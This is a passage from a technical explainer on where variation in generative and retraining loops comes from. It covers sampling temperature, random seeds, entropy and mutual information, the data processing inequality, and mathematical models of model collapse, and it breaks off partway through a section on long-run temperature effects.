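# Sampling randomness and prompt variation as pseudo-novelty in generative loops

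## Where variation in a generative loop comes from

In a generative loop, the output of an AI model becomes input or training data for that model or another one. Examples include a program that repeatedly asks a chatbot to improve its own draft and, on a much larger scale, a company that trains its next language model partly on text from its last one. Such loops often produce different text on every run, even from the same start, because the software picks words partly by chance and whoever runs the loop can change the instructions between steps. The output can look like a steady supply of new ideas, but whether it is depends on where the differences come from.

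### Two kinds of loop

In a frozen-model loop, only the text or image changes, while the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) built a very simple loop of this kind in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*. They told a model to rephrase a sentence, then had it rephrase each result in turn for 50 rounds, with the same instruction and no memory of earlier rounds. The open model Qwen2.5-7B changed "We begin with a prologue" to "We start with a prologue", then went back to "begin", then to "start" again. The model took its most probable word at every step, so chance played no part. Rewriting loops often settle on recurring outputs like these. A small set of outputs that a loop keeps returning to from many starting points is called an attractor.

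In a retraining loop the weights change too, since each generation of the model trains on output of the one before. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) ran one with StableLM-2-1.6B, a small language model. In each generation the current model continued 4,200 encyclopedia paragraph openings of 8 to 16 words each. A quality filter kept 2,100 of the continuations, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. That copy wrote the next batch, so only text passed from one generation to the next.

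Retraining a model on model output can narrow the range of meanings or types it produces. *RAG Collapse* (2026) uses a die to show the simplest way this happens. If you roll a fair die ten times, there is about a one in six chance that no 2 comes up. If you then reweight the die to match those ten rolls, it can never show a 2.

A loop is closed if it receives nothing from outside except random numbers. An external signal is any other input that depends on the world or the task, and not only on the model's own state. Examples are fresh human writing and the result of running a program to see whether it works. Liu and Han's loop is not quite closed by this definition, because every prompt includes a few words of human prose.

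### How a model draws its next word

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which a customer-service program must choose between looking up an order (0.637), passing the case to a person (0.202), asking a question (0.142) and refusing the request (0.019). Greedy decoding always picks the most probable option. Sampling lays the four probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, draws a random number in that range, and picks the option whose segment contains it, so a draw of 0.7 would pass the case to a person. The model then adds the chosen token to the text and scores its vocabulary again, so one different draw near the beginning can change everything after it.

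Temperature is a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities before the draw. Marchi, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning*, write it as an operation on the probabilities themselves. Raise each one to the power 1/T, then divide by the total so that they add up to 1 again:

new pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

If a model gives two possible next words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, sampling at temperature T = 1 leaves them unchanged. At T = 0.5, the exponent 1/T is 2, so the probabilities are squared to 0.64 and 0.04, then rescaled to about 0.94 and 0.06. At T = 2, the exponent is 1/2, so their square roots, about 0.894 and 0.447, are rescaled to about 0.67 and 0.33. The odds are 4 to 1 at T = 1, 16 to 1 at T = 0.5, and 2 to 1 at T = 2.

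Changing the temperature doesn't change the ranking of outcomes, so the most likely outcome stays the most likely. It also can't make an impossible outcome possible, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. The die with no chance of rolling a 2 still has none at T = 2 or T = 200.

A second setting, top-p, removes the least probable tokens. The software ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest group from the top whose probabilities add up to at least p, and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. In the customer-service case with p = 0.95, the first three options add up to 0.981, so refusing the request is excluded. Top-p therefore works against a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen.

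The random numbers come from a deterministic algorithm that starts from a number called the random seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence of draws. The seed is unrelated to the content of the text, but it determined whether the text stayed varied in two of Liu and Han's runs, which differed in one line of code. In both runs, the serving software used the same random numbers for every prompt in a batch. The first run used seed 42 in every generation, while the second used 42, then 1042, then 2042 and so on. After three generations, the share of four-word sequences that were unique had fallen from 0.98 to 0.15 in the first run, but only to 0.95 in the second. Training had raised the probability of the words the draws selected, and repeating the same draws favored those words even more strongly. Giving each prompt its own seed also prevented the damage, even when those seeds repeated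 in every generation.

Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all accidental variation. Hydari and Iqbal explain that commercial servers process many customers' requests together, and that which requests are batched together can alter the rounding in the arithmetic. When two tokens are nearly tied, the rounding may determine which one is chosen, so the output can vary for reasons unrelated to the subject of the text.

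### What can change outside the draw

Prompt variation means changing the instruction, persona or starting text between runs or steps. An operator can also swap the model. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let groups of language models talk among themselves for hundreds of rounds. They rewrote the prompts and personas in six ways, put models from different families in one conversation, injected a disturbance every 30 rounds, and ran five temperatures from 0 to 2.

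It helps to ask who or what wrote each such change. Geng and colleagues took the starting sentences for their experiment from collections of book, film-script and BBC news text, all written by people. A news sentence may report an event from after the model's training ended, in which case the loop starts with information the model did not have.

An instruction adds whatever information its author put in it to the loop. "Rephrase this" adds very little. "Rewrite this for a patient with a penicillin allergy, who must not take amoxicillin" adds a medical fact that a weak model might not have applied unprompted. Personas add outside information when a researcher takes them from interviews with real people, but not when the model invents them, because they then come from the same probabilities as everything else it writes.

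Swapping the model is harder to classify. A second model trained on different data may well have learned things the first did not, so its text is an external signal for the first model. But once both models are in the loop, they have no other source of new information. When Geng and colleagues alternated GPT-4o mini with DeepSeek V4 Flash, some sentences still recurred.

Finally, some systems look up information as they run. A program that reads a live database gives a different answer on Tuesday because a record changed on Monday. Someone comparing the two answers may find it hard to tell whether the difference reflects a change in the world or only random sampling. Stating this distinction exactly requires two definitions.

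### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy is a measure of how unpredictable an output is. The formula comes from Claude Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), the founding paper of information theory:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The choice between the two words, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, has an entropy of 0.72 bits. Lowering the temperature to T = 0.5 reduces this to 0.32 bits, and raising it to T = 2 increases it to 0.92 bits.

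Shannon's entropy formula doesn't take meaning into account, so high entropy is no sign that anyone has learned anything. Shannon left meaning out deliberately because it was irrelevant to the engineering problem of transmitting a message. For a given alphabet, entropy is highest when every letter is equally likely, which makes the text gibberish. Shannon estimated that ordinary English is roughly half redundant, so a page of random letters has about twice the entropy of a page of prose.

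Mutual information measures how much one thing tells about another. For a fact about the world X and an output Y it is

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once Y is known. If Y settles the matter, the mutual information is the whole of H(X). If X and Y are independent it is zero.

Shannon gave an example that shows why counting correct symbols instead would be misleading. A line sends 1,000 binary digits a second, with zeros and ones equally likely, and noise flips one in a hundred. The line transmits 919 bits a second rather than 990 because the receiver doesn't know which digits are wrong. If the noise grows until the digits received have no connection with those sent, the line transmits no information, but half the digits are still right by chance, as they would be if the receiver tossed a coin for each one.

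Sampling from a language model works like the same coin toss. Suppose someone asks a model when a certain bridge opened, and its training has left it with two candidates, 1931 with probability 0.8 and 1932 with probability 0.2. Repeated runs will give a mixture of the two, and raising the temperature makes 1932 more frequent and increases the entropy of the answers. But someone who already knows these probabilities learns nothing about the bridge when the ninth run gives 1932, only the result of that draw. A photograph of the plaque on the bridge could remove all the remaining doubt without any randomness.

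Sampling revealed an alternative here that a reader may find useful, whereas greedy decoding would have printed 1931 every time. But the model already had both answers, and sampling only chose between them. Below, "pseudo-novelty" means variation that adds no information about the world beyond what the loop already held. The term describes the source of the variation and doesn't imply that the text is bad, or even that the reader has seen it before.

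Randomly picking personas from a list works in the same way. One pick from 128 has 7 bits of entropy, but the list's information about people was already there when it was written, and random selection adds none. In *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, Li, Sun and Deng (2026) base a formal argument about which loops can improve a model on this distinction between randomness and information.

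### Variety of words and variety of meaning

Researchers seldom measure mutual information in a real loop, because that would require a probability distribution over the state of the world. Instead, they measure diversity, which comes in two main forms.

Lexical diversity is variety of words and phrasings. Liu and Han measure it as the share of unique four-word sequences. Kong and colleagues count all the different words a conversation has used so far, a total that can never fall. *The Geometry of Creative Variability* (2025) compares the vocabularies of two texts by dividing the number of words they share by the number of different words in both together, then subtracting the result from 1. "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue" share four words out of six, so the distance between them is one third, which is a fair amount of change for a loop that has only swapped a verb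 for its synonym.

Semantic diversity is variety of meaning. To measure it, researchers pass each text through a separate model that turns it into an embedding, a long list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. For two embeddings a and b, the cosine distance is

1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries and |a| is the length of a. It is 0 when the two point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposed. With only two entries, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.8 and so a distance of 0.2. The semantic diversity of a whole set of texts is usually the average distance over all pairs.

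Vocabulary and semantic diversity can move in opposite directions. When Kong and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 2, the vocabulary of one model's conversations grew about 36-fold while their semantic diversity shrank. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) found that vocabulary shrank over time in the conversations it studied, while meanings stayed varied.

Measured diversity also depends on what the embedding captures. *emb-diversity* (2026) compared about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. The average distances were nearly equal with an embedding built to capture meaning (0.825 for people and 0.824 for models), but differed widely with one built to capture style (0.348 and 0.089). Neither kind of diversity is mutual information. For example, a model that alternates between 1931 and 1932 scores higher on variety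 than one that always gives the right year.

In the run with the repeated seed, the random draws themselves reduced the variety. This is a reason not to assume, as people commonly do, that random draws and reworded prompts at least keep a closed loop going for longer, even if they can't keep it going forever. We therefore need to ask whether the variation in a generative loop adds anything about the world that the loop did not already hold and, if it doesn't, whether it postpones, prevents or causes narrowing.

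## The proof that random draws carry no information about the world, and its limits

A short proof shows that random draws can't add information about the world to a closed loop. It uses the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, which states that processing data can't increase the information it contains about its source. Li and colleagues apply this to models that train on their own output. The proof is sound, but people often conclude more from it than it supports, and it doesn't account for limits on a learner's computing power.

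### The proof step by step

The proof involves four quantities. X is the part of the world that the model should learn about, such as the year a bridge opened or which programs run correctly. D is the training data. R stands for all the random numbers in the process, including those that set the starting weights, shuffle the training examples and pick words. Z is the trained model, which training makes out of the data and the random numbers:

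Z = f(D, R)

Li and colleagues assume that X affects the model only through the data, D. Someone who knew D could not predict the trained model any better by also learning X.

The argument also needs conditional mutual information. I(X;Z|D) is the number of bits that Z adds about X for someone who already has D. The information in D and Z together is the information in one of them plus whatever the other adds, and the order makes no difference:

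I(X;D,Z) = I(X;D) + I(X;Z|D)

I(X;D,Z) = I(X;Z) + I(X;D|Z)

By the assumption, the model adds nothing for someone who has the data, so I(X;Z|D) is zero. Setting the two right-hand sides equal then gives

I(X;Z) = I(X;D) − I(X;D|Z)

The last term is the information about X that is in the data but not in the model. It can't be negative, so the model contains at most as much information about X as the data does.

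The same rule covers the random numbers:

I(X;D,R) = I(X;D) + I(X;R|D)

If R adds no information about X once the data D are known, the last term is zero and I(X;D,R) = I(X;D). Even a learner that received every random number along with the data could therefore have at most I(X;D) information about X.

The condition has to hold for someone who already has the data, because two things can be uninformative separately but informative together. For example, if a cipher combines each bit of a message with a random key bit, neither the key nor the coded text alone carries any information about the message, but together they reveal it. Random seeds normally have no such connection with the training data. But if a researcher trains 20 models from 20 seeds and keeps the one that does best on an exam about X, the winning seed depends on the world because the exam does. Even then, a choice among 20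 seeds can convey at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits.

In a closed retraining loop, model Zₜ writes the data on which the next model, Zₜ₊₁, trains. Everything after Zₜ depends on the world only through Zₜ, so

I(X;Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X;Zₜ)

This holds in every generation, at any temperature and with any seeds. It also holds if the prompts vary, as long as the model itself writes the new ones.

An external signal S raises the ceiling:

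I(X;Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X;Zₜ) + I(X;S|Zₜ)

Li and colleagues call a loop "information-open" if S carries information about X that the data does not, and "information-closed" if no such signal enters. Their examples of S include a program that checks proofs, an environment in which software runs, and a fixed scoring rubric. The last term measures only information that the current model lacks. A pass-or-fail result can add at most one bit, and it adds nothing if the model could have predicted it. A judge that keeps retraining on its own verdicts stops being an external signal.

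An archived copy of the original data also counts as a signal once the model has lost some of the information in it. The copy can restore that information, but it can't raise the model's information about X above I(X;D). Liu and Han's loop had an anchor of this kind, because each generation started from a fresh copy of the original model.

### A coin and its witnesses

Suppose X is the result of a fair coin toss and D is the report of a witness who is right 90% of the time. Before the report there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the coin. After it the odds are 9 to 1, which leaves

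−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits

so the report carries 0.53 bits about the coin.

If we toss an unrelated second coin and write its result, R, next to the report, there are four equally likely combinations instead of two, so the entropy rises from 1 bit to 2. The information about the first coin is still 0.53 bits, because R doesn't change the 9-to-1 odds.

Randomness can also affect the report itself. If it flips the report 10% of the time, the result is wrong whenever exactly one of the two errors occurs, which has probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. That leaves 0.68 bits of uncertainty, and the information falls to 0.32 bits.

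A second witness, who is also right 90% of the time and makes mistakes independently, adds information. The two witnesses agree 82% of the time, and when they do, they are right in almost 99% of cases, which leaves 0.095 bits of uncertainty. When they disagree, their reports cancel out and the full bit of uncertainty remains. The average uncertainty is 0.26 bits, so the two reports together carry 0.74 bits. The second report would carry 0.53 bits alone but adds only 0.21 here, because much of it repeats the first.

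| What the learner has | Entropy (bits) | Information about the coin (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One report | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| One report and a random bit | 2.00 | 0.53 |
| One report after 10% noise | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Two independent reports | 1.68 | 0.74 |

Adding the random bit produces the highest entropy in the table but no gain in information. *Claude E Shannon and Information Theory* (2018) quotes a passage on confusing the two from a book by Shannon and the mathematician Warren Weaver. Noise makes a received signal less predictable, so the signal seems to carry more information. The passage calls part of that information "spurious and undesirable" and subtracts it. The report with the random bit has 2 bits of entropy, of which 1 bit comes from the second coin and 0.47 from the witness's mistakes. Subtracting both leaves 0.53 bits of information.

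Ordinary sampling works like the 10% noise. A model that has learned correctly from the first report gives the reported side a probability of 0.9. Greedy decoding prints that side every time, so it passes on all 0.53 bits, while a single draw at temperature 1 prints the other side 10% of the time and passes on only 0.32 bits.

### What the proof leaves open

The inequality limits the outputs' information about X but not their variety. Suppose a loop copies the witness's report from round to round, flipping it 10% of the time. The report's information about the coin falls from 0.53 bits to 0.32, 0.20 and 0.12 in the first three rounds, and to about 0.005 after ten. The report is still equally likely to be heads or tails in every round, so its entropy stays at 1 bit. If the loop instead kept the report intact and appended a new random bit each round, the output's entropy would grow without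 limit while its information about the coin stayed at 0.53 bits.

Both loops are closed and neither narrows, so the data processing inequality doesn't imply that random variation can only delay the narrowing of a closed loop. If that claim is true, it must be because of how real models sample and train.

The inequality also doesn't force a loop to lose information. Li and colleagues describe collapse as the predicted outcome of a closed loop but accept that a loop could in principle preserve everything. They expect a loss in practice because each generation trains on a limited sample and makes errors in fitting it. Those are reasonable grounds, but they are facts about training and don't follow from the inequality. The weights in a frozen-model loop never change, so they lose nothing. Kong and colleagues treat theorems about retraining as only an analogy for models in conversation.

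A loop can lose information in every round and still keep some of it indefinitely. If the chance of flipping the coin report is 10% in the first round, 1% in the second, 0.1% in the third and so on, the information levels off at about 0.30 bits. How much survives in a real loop depends on how much is lost in each round, which the inequality doesn't specify.

Fresh samples can also reveal information that the model contains but hasn't yet output. Suppose a reader sees only the printed answers of the model that gives the reported side a probability of 0.9. One sample gives the reader 0.32 bits about the coin, two give 0.41, and three give 0.47. More samples bring the total closer to 0.53 bits but never above it, because they can only help the reader work out what the witness reported.

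For the same reason, text in a frozen-model loop can become more informative. A chatbot that expands its own one-line outline into a page may add many true facts from its weights. The ceiling applies to the weights and the text together, and those facts were already in the weights, but someone who reads only the text still learns from the later drafts.

### Better scores without new information

Training a model on its own output sometimes improves its performance, even if it can't gain information from that output. To explain this, *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) proposes that models contain "hidden knowledge" that is hard to extract, and that self-training makes it easier to reach. The gain is in computation, since the model does the same task with less work or fewer mistakes.

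Greedy decoding can hide knowledge that a model contains. Suppose a model starts its answer with word A with probability 0.6 and with word B with probability 0.4. Two equally likely continuations follow A, so each of those full answers has a probability of 0.3. Only one continuation follows B, so that full answer has a probability of 0.4. Greedy decoding starts with A and misses the most probable full answer. Finding the most probable answer is very hard in general, since the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length, but calculating the probability of a given answer is easy.

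Random draws help here by searching the model's possible answers. Huang and colleagues drew 50 answers per question and kept the one the model gave the highest probability. Across seven models and six tasks, this often beat greedy decoding. They then trained some of the models on the kept answers, still without telling them which were correct, and this built much of the benefit into the weights.

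In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a model on its own solutions without even a self-check. They sampled one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, removed only empty answers and one-line stubs, and trained the model on the rest without running any of the programs. The share of problems on a coding benchmark that Qwen3-30B-Instruct solved at the first attempt rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. On the hard problems, the share it solved at least once in five attempts rose from 31.1% to 54.1%, so one round of this training didn't leave it stuck on a single approach. The loop wasn't strictly closed, because the problem statements came from outside, but those statements didn't include solutions.

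Changing the temperature of the original model had a much smaller effect, with scores staying between 41.3% and 43.5%. Zhang and colleagues explain the difference by two kinds of position in a program. Where several continuations are good, such as a loop or a recursive call, a high temperature helps the model explore them, but where only one token is right, it leads to mistakes. No single temperature setting can suit both. The researchers had cut off the least probable tokens when sampling the training data, and training on that data taught the model to drop bad options where only one token was right and keep alternatives elsewhere.

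Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing a truly closed loop in *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*. They gave a model no prompt, only the marker that opens a document, and trained it on about 5 million tokens of its own output. A small Qwen model improved at reasoning, mathematics and code. Training on the same amount of ordinary text from a public collection didn't produce the gains in mathematics and code. Some of the improvement was brief. At a temperature of 1.25, the score on school mathematics problems jumped early and then fell back toward its starting level.

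Two further results suggest that the training brought out abilities the model already had. A small LLaMA model trained the same way gained nothing in mathematics and got worse at code. The Qwen model also improved less when Alemohammad and colleagues trained it on text from Qwen3-8B, a larger and more capable model, than when they trained it on its own text. If the benefit came from facts in the text, the stronger model's text should have helped more.

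Self-training can also hurt performance, as *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) found when training on unfiltered generations. The paper warned that this practice can reinforce systematic mistakes. That is also consistent with the inequality, since a model can get better at expressing a wrong belief as easily as a right one.

### Learning from computation alone

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) raises the strongest objection. It argues that computation can create information that a learner didn't have in any form it could use. Shannon's measures assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Given the product of two large primes, such an observer learns nothing from being told the primes, because it can compute them. A real observer may be unable to find them in a lifetime, and would learn a great deal from being told.

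Finzi and colleagues therefore define information relative to a time limit. Let Y be a dataset, and consider all the programs P that can, within the limit, both generate data and calculate the probability of any given dataset. Each program has a length |P| in bits. Now choose the program P* that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(Y)]

where E is the average over the datasets that might occur. The first term is the cost of writing down a model of the data. The second is the average cost of writing down the data itself once you have the model. The two parts of this minimum are their new measures:

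epiplexity of Y = |P*|

time-bounded entropy of Y = E[log₂ 1/P*(Y)]

Epiplexity is the amount of structure that an observer with this time limit can learn from the data. Time-bounded entropy is what remains unpredictable to that observer. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either. A long run of fair coin tosses has maximal entropy but almost no epiplexity, because the best model, "all sequences are equally likely", is a very short program.

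A dataset can contain a lot of information but little structure. Finzi and colleagues estimated both by training neural networks on web text, chess games and small images. The images had the most total information but the least epiplexity, which is their measure of structure. More than 99% of the information in the images was random, mostly the unpredictable values of individual pixels.

Their clearest evidence that computation can create structure comes from cellular automata. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at once. A fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbors, and there are 256 possible rules. The researchers trained language models to look at a row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later. The programs that produced the data were almost identical, did the same amount of work and involved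 no randomness after the starting row. The results were very different:

- Rule 15 produces a simple repeating pattern. The models learned it quickly, and both measures were low.
- Rule 30 produces rows that looked random to the models. Training made no progress, so entropy was maximal and epiplexity close to zero.
- Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide. The models kept improving slowly as they trained, and epiplexity was high.

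An observer with enough computing power could ignore the traveling patterns and apply rule 54 the required number of times, so the patterns are worth learning only as a shortcut. In a related experiment, models that wrote out intermediate steps did worse at first, but beyond a certain amount of computing they suddenly did better, and the measured epiplexity dropped sharply. They had probably switched to applying the rule itself, which takes a much shorter program.

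AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, became superhuman at chess by training only on games against itself. The rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes, but AlphaZero's networks have tens of millions of parameters. A short program could in theory play perfectly by following every line of play to its end, but this would take impossibly long. Finzi and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero's own computation produced the information in its networks.

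AlphaZero's loop is open in Li and colleagues' sense, since the rules decide who won each game, but this doesn't remove the objection. The best move in any position follows from the rules, so someone who has the rules has no uncertainty about it in Shannon's sense, and the mutual information between the best move and anything else is zero. The data processing inequality still holds, but only trivially, because both sides are zero.

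Gwern Branwen's essay *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* similarly argues that the inequality "means much less than meets the eye". No one can run the best possible inference on a dataset, so what a model learns from its data also depends on how much computing is used to process it. A language model trained on games played by the chess engine Stockfish improves because it absorbs the results of the engine's search, even though the games contain nothing that doesn't follow from the rules.

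This is a good argument against people who cite the inequality to show that synthetic data must be worthless, but it doesn't help with facts that could have been otherwise. More computing can find a better chess move or a proof of a theorem, because both follow from what the loop already has. But if nothing else in the model bears on whether the bridge opened in 1931 or 1932, no amount of computing will settle it. A proof that the loop works out adds no Shannon information, but it would be wrong to call it pseudo-novelty, which is variation that comes from the draws or the wording. The objection matters to pseudo-novelty only if random draws can also supply learnable structure.

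### What a limited observer can learn from random numbers

Finzi and colleagues show that they can't. The deterministic algorithm behind a language model's draws is a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short seed into a long sequence. To an unlimited observer, the sequence contains only as much entropy as the seed. To a limited observer who doesn't know the seed, the output of a good generator is indistinguishable from coin tosses. For a generator that turns a seed into n bits, Finzi and colleagues prove that

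n − 2 − nε < time-bounded entropy ≤ n + c

epiplexity ≤ c + nε

Here c is a constant, and ε is the largest margin by which any feasible test can beat chance at telling the output from true randomness. The proof applies to generators of cryptographic strength, for which ε is extremely small, and to any observer whose running time grows no faster than some power of the length of the data. If such a generator stretches a 128-bit seed to a million bits, the output's Shannon entropy is at most 128 bits, but a time-limited observer sees close to a million bits of entropy and almost no structure to learn.

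So computation can create both entropy and structure, while a random number generator creates only entropy. The two accounts of information differ on AlphaZero and rule 54, but under both, a learner learns nothing from the random draws themselves.

The definition of epiplexity also limits what a learner can get from plain sampling. Suppose a language model Q generates the text, and the learner has enough time to run Q. Then Q is one of the candidate programs for describing the text. No program can predict Q's output better on average than Q does, so a program longer than Q would take more bits to write down without shortening the description of the text. The epiplexity of the text is therefore at most |Q|, the length of Q, which means such a learner can't find more structure in the text than Q already contains.

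That limit no longer applies when a loop does work that the learner can't repeat, such as a long search or many rounds of rewriting with the earlier drafts thrown away. The result may contain structure new to the learner, as with rule 54, or it may only look random, as with rule 30. Finzi and colleagues also caution that epiplexity measures the amount of structure, whether or not it is relevant to a given task. A loop could write the history of an invented kingdom, with consistent dates and family trees, and a model could learn a lot from it without learning anything about the real world.

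## Mathematical models of retraining at different temperatures

The data processing inequality limits how much information about the world a closed loop can contain, but it doesn't explain why a retraining loop would narrow. In a very simple mathematical model of retraining, random draws alone cause the narrowing. Raising the temperature can stop this kind of narrowing, but it also erases what the trained model learned.

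### How random draws narrow a loop

Imagine a model that can produce only a fixed set of outputs, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. To make the next generation, we draw N outputs at a temperature of 1 and give each output a new probability equal to its share of the sample. If output A comes up 23 times in 100 draws, its new probability is 0.23. A convenient measure of diversity is the chance that two outputs from the same model differ:

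D = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

D is 0 for a model that always produces the same output, and 0.9 for one with ten equally likely outputs.

Now take two outputs from the new model. Each amounts to a random pick from the N samples, and both picks can land on the same sample. That happens with probability 1/N, and the two outputs are then identical. Otherwise the picks land on two separate samples, which the old model drew independently, so they differ with probability D. The expected diversity of the next generation is therefore

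E[Dₜ₊₁] = (1 − 1/N) Dₜ

With N = 100, diversity falls by an average of 1% per generation and halves in about 69 generations. With N = 10,000, it halves in about 6,900 generations.

Nothing in this loop favors one output over another. An output with a probability of 0.2 may become more or less likely in a particular run, but on average its probability in the next generation is still 0.2. As with the reweighted die, though, an output missing from one sample can never return. An output with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of being absent from 100 draws. Eventually only one output is left. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) gives the chance that it is output i as pᵢ, its original probability. If we ran the loop thousands of times, the surviving outputs would together reproduce the original distribution, even though each run ends with only one.

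Biologists call this process genetic drift, and their standard model of it, the Wright-Fisher model, has the same formula. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) pointed out the connection to language models. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, compares it to rare surnames dying out in small villages. When *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) applied the same loop to simple models that predict each word from the few before it, rare words and phrases disappeared first.

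The formula assumes that the N draws are independent, but Liu and Han reused a seed, so their thousands of samples contained far fewer independent draws. In four of the chains they ran this way, a single phrase appeared in at least 99% of the samples after three generations. This loss of variety didn't occur at a lower temperature of 0.7, presumably because random draws affect fewer word choices when the most likely words are even more probable.

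Neural networks also don't copy frequencies exactly. When Gilestro ran small networks through the same loop, the ones that generated sequences gave some probability to items they had never seen, so they lost diversity more slowly than the formula predicts. An image generator instead concentrated on its most common outputs, going from 30 kinds of image to one within 15 generations.

In image models, narrowing usually means outputs bunching together rather than particular outputs disappearing, since no model could produce every possible image anyway. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found this in diffusion models, which turn random noise into pictures. Each model was trained only on pictures from the previous model. Early generations produced new images, but later ones copied their training images. The change was slower with larger training sets, and models that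 started with only 1,024 pictures were already copying in the first generation. Starting every picture from fresh noise did not prevent the copying.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

In the loops above, each generation's outputs replace the previous training data. Chance has a very different effect under the alternative, which researchers call accumulation, where all earlier data is kept and new outputs are added to it.

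Suppose a dataset contains k samples. A model fitted exactly to it produces one more output, which we add. Again, take two random picks from the enlarged dataset. They both land on the new sample with probability 1/(k+1)², and are then identical. In every other case they differ with probability D, because the new sample was itself a random pick from the old dataset. So

E[Dₖ₊₁] = (1 − 1/(k+1)²) Dₖ

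These factors approach 1 so quickly that their product doesn't fall to zero. Starting from 100 real samples, their full product is 100/101, so expected diversity falls by about 1% however long the loop runs. By comparison, the replacement loop with N = 100 loses half its diversity by the time it has produced 6,900 outputs.

The original samples never leave the dataset, but after 9,900 additions they make up only 1% of it. The loop stays diverse because each new output changes the dataset's composition less than the one before, so a late run of unlucky draws has little effect. Adding outputs in batches also preserves diversity, and with batches of 100 the total loss is about 0.6%.

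This is a counterexample to the claim that random variation can only delay narrowing. The loop receives no new information after the start, yet it never narrows much. This holds only if the model fits its data without bias and the operator samples at a temperature of exactly 1.

### How temperature compounds

To isolate the effect of temperature, suppose each generation trains on an unlimited number of samples that replace the old data. Chance then plays no part. Sampling at temperature T raises the odds between any two outputs to the power 1/T, the next model learns the new odds, and the same thing happens again. After g generations, odds of r to 1 have become

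r^(1/T^g) to 1

| Temperature | Start | 1 generation | 2 generations | 3 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 16 | 256 | 65,536 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.19 |

Small departures from a temperature of 1 also compound. At T = 0.9, odds of 4 to 1 become about 53 to 1 after ten generations and about 90,000 to 1 after twenty.

In the bridge example, the model started with odds of 4 to 1 in favor of 1931 over 1932. At T = 0.5 the loop soon answers 1931 almost every time, which is correct only if the bridge opened in 1931. At T = 2 the two years become almost equally likely. The entropy of the answer rises toward its maximum of 1 bit, while the answer becomes less informative about the bridge.

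With unlimited samples, someone who knew the temperature and the number of generations could work out the original odds from the flattened ones. But after ten generations at T = 2, the odds are about 1.001 to 1, and it would take about two million answers for the gap between the two years to be as large as the sampling error. A loop that trains on a few thousand samples has therefore permanently lost the original preference.

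High temperature can also counteract the narrowing caused by finite samples, because it makes outputs that have become rare more likely. If a model has two possible outputs and one has a probability of 1%, that output makes up about 9% of samples at T = 2. Its chance of being absent from 100 draws falls from 37% at T = 1 to about 1 in 14,000. With only a few possible outputs, high temperature can therefore prevent narrowing but still erase what the model learned. With very many possible outputs, it can't prevent narrowing, because 100 draws can contain at most 100 different outputs.

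### What happens in the long run

Marchi and colleagues combine temperature with accumulation. Their process starts with a model trained on a set of real samples. The model produces an output at the chosen temperature, the output joins the dataset, the model trains on the enlarged dataset, and the cycle repeats. If θₖ is the list of each output's share of the dataset when it has k samples, then

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + [τ(θₖ) − θₖ + error + noise] / (k+1)

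Here τ(θₖ) is the list of probabilities after the temperature adjustment. The difference τ(θₖ) − θₖ is the systematic change caused by temperature, the error comes from imperfect training, and the noise comes from the random draw. Dividing by k + 1 makes the steps smaller as k grows.

The theorems depend on two assumptions. First, the temperature setting must preserve the ranking of the outputs. It must also either leave the probabilities unchanged, always narrow the gap between the most and least likely outputs in any group, or always widen it. Ordinary temperature meets these requirements, since it leaves the probabilities unchanged at T = 1, narrows the gap at T > 1 and widens it at T < 1. Second, the model must reproduce the frequencies in its dataset to within some small error. The results also hold if the loop adds a limited batch of outputs before each round of training.

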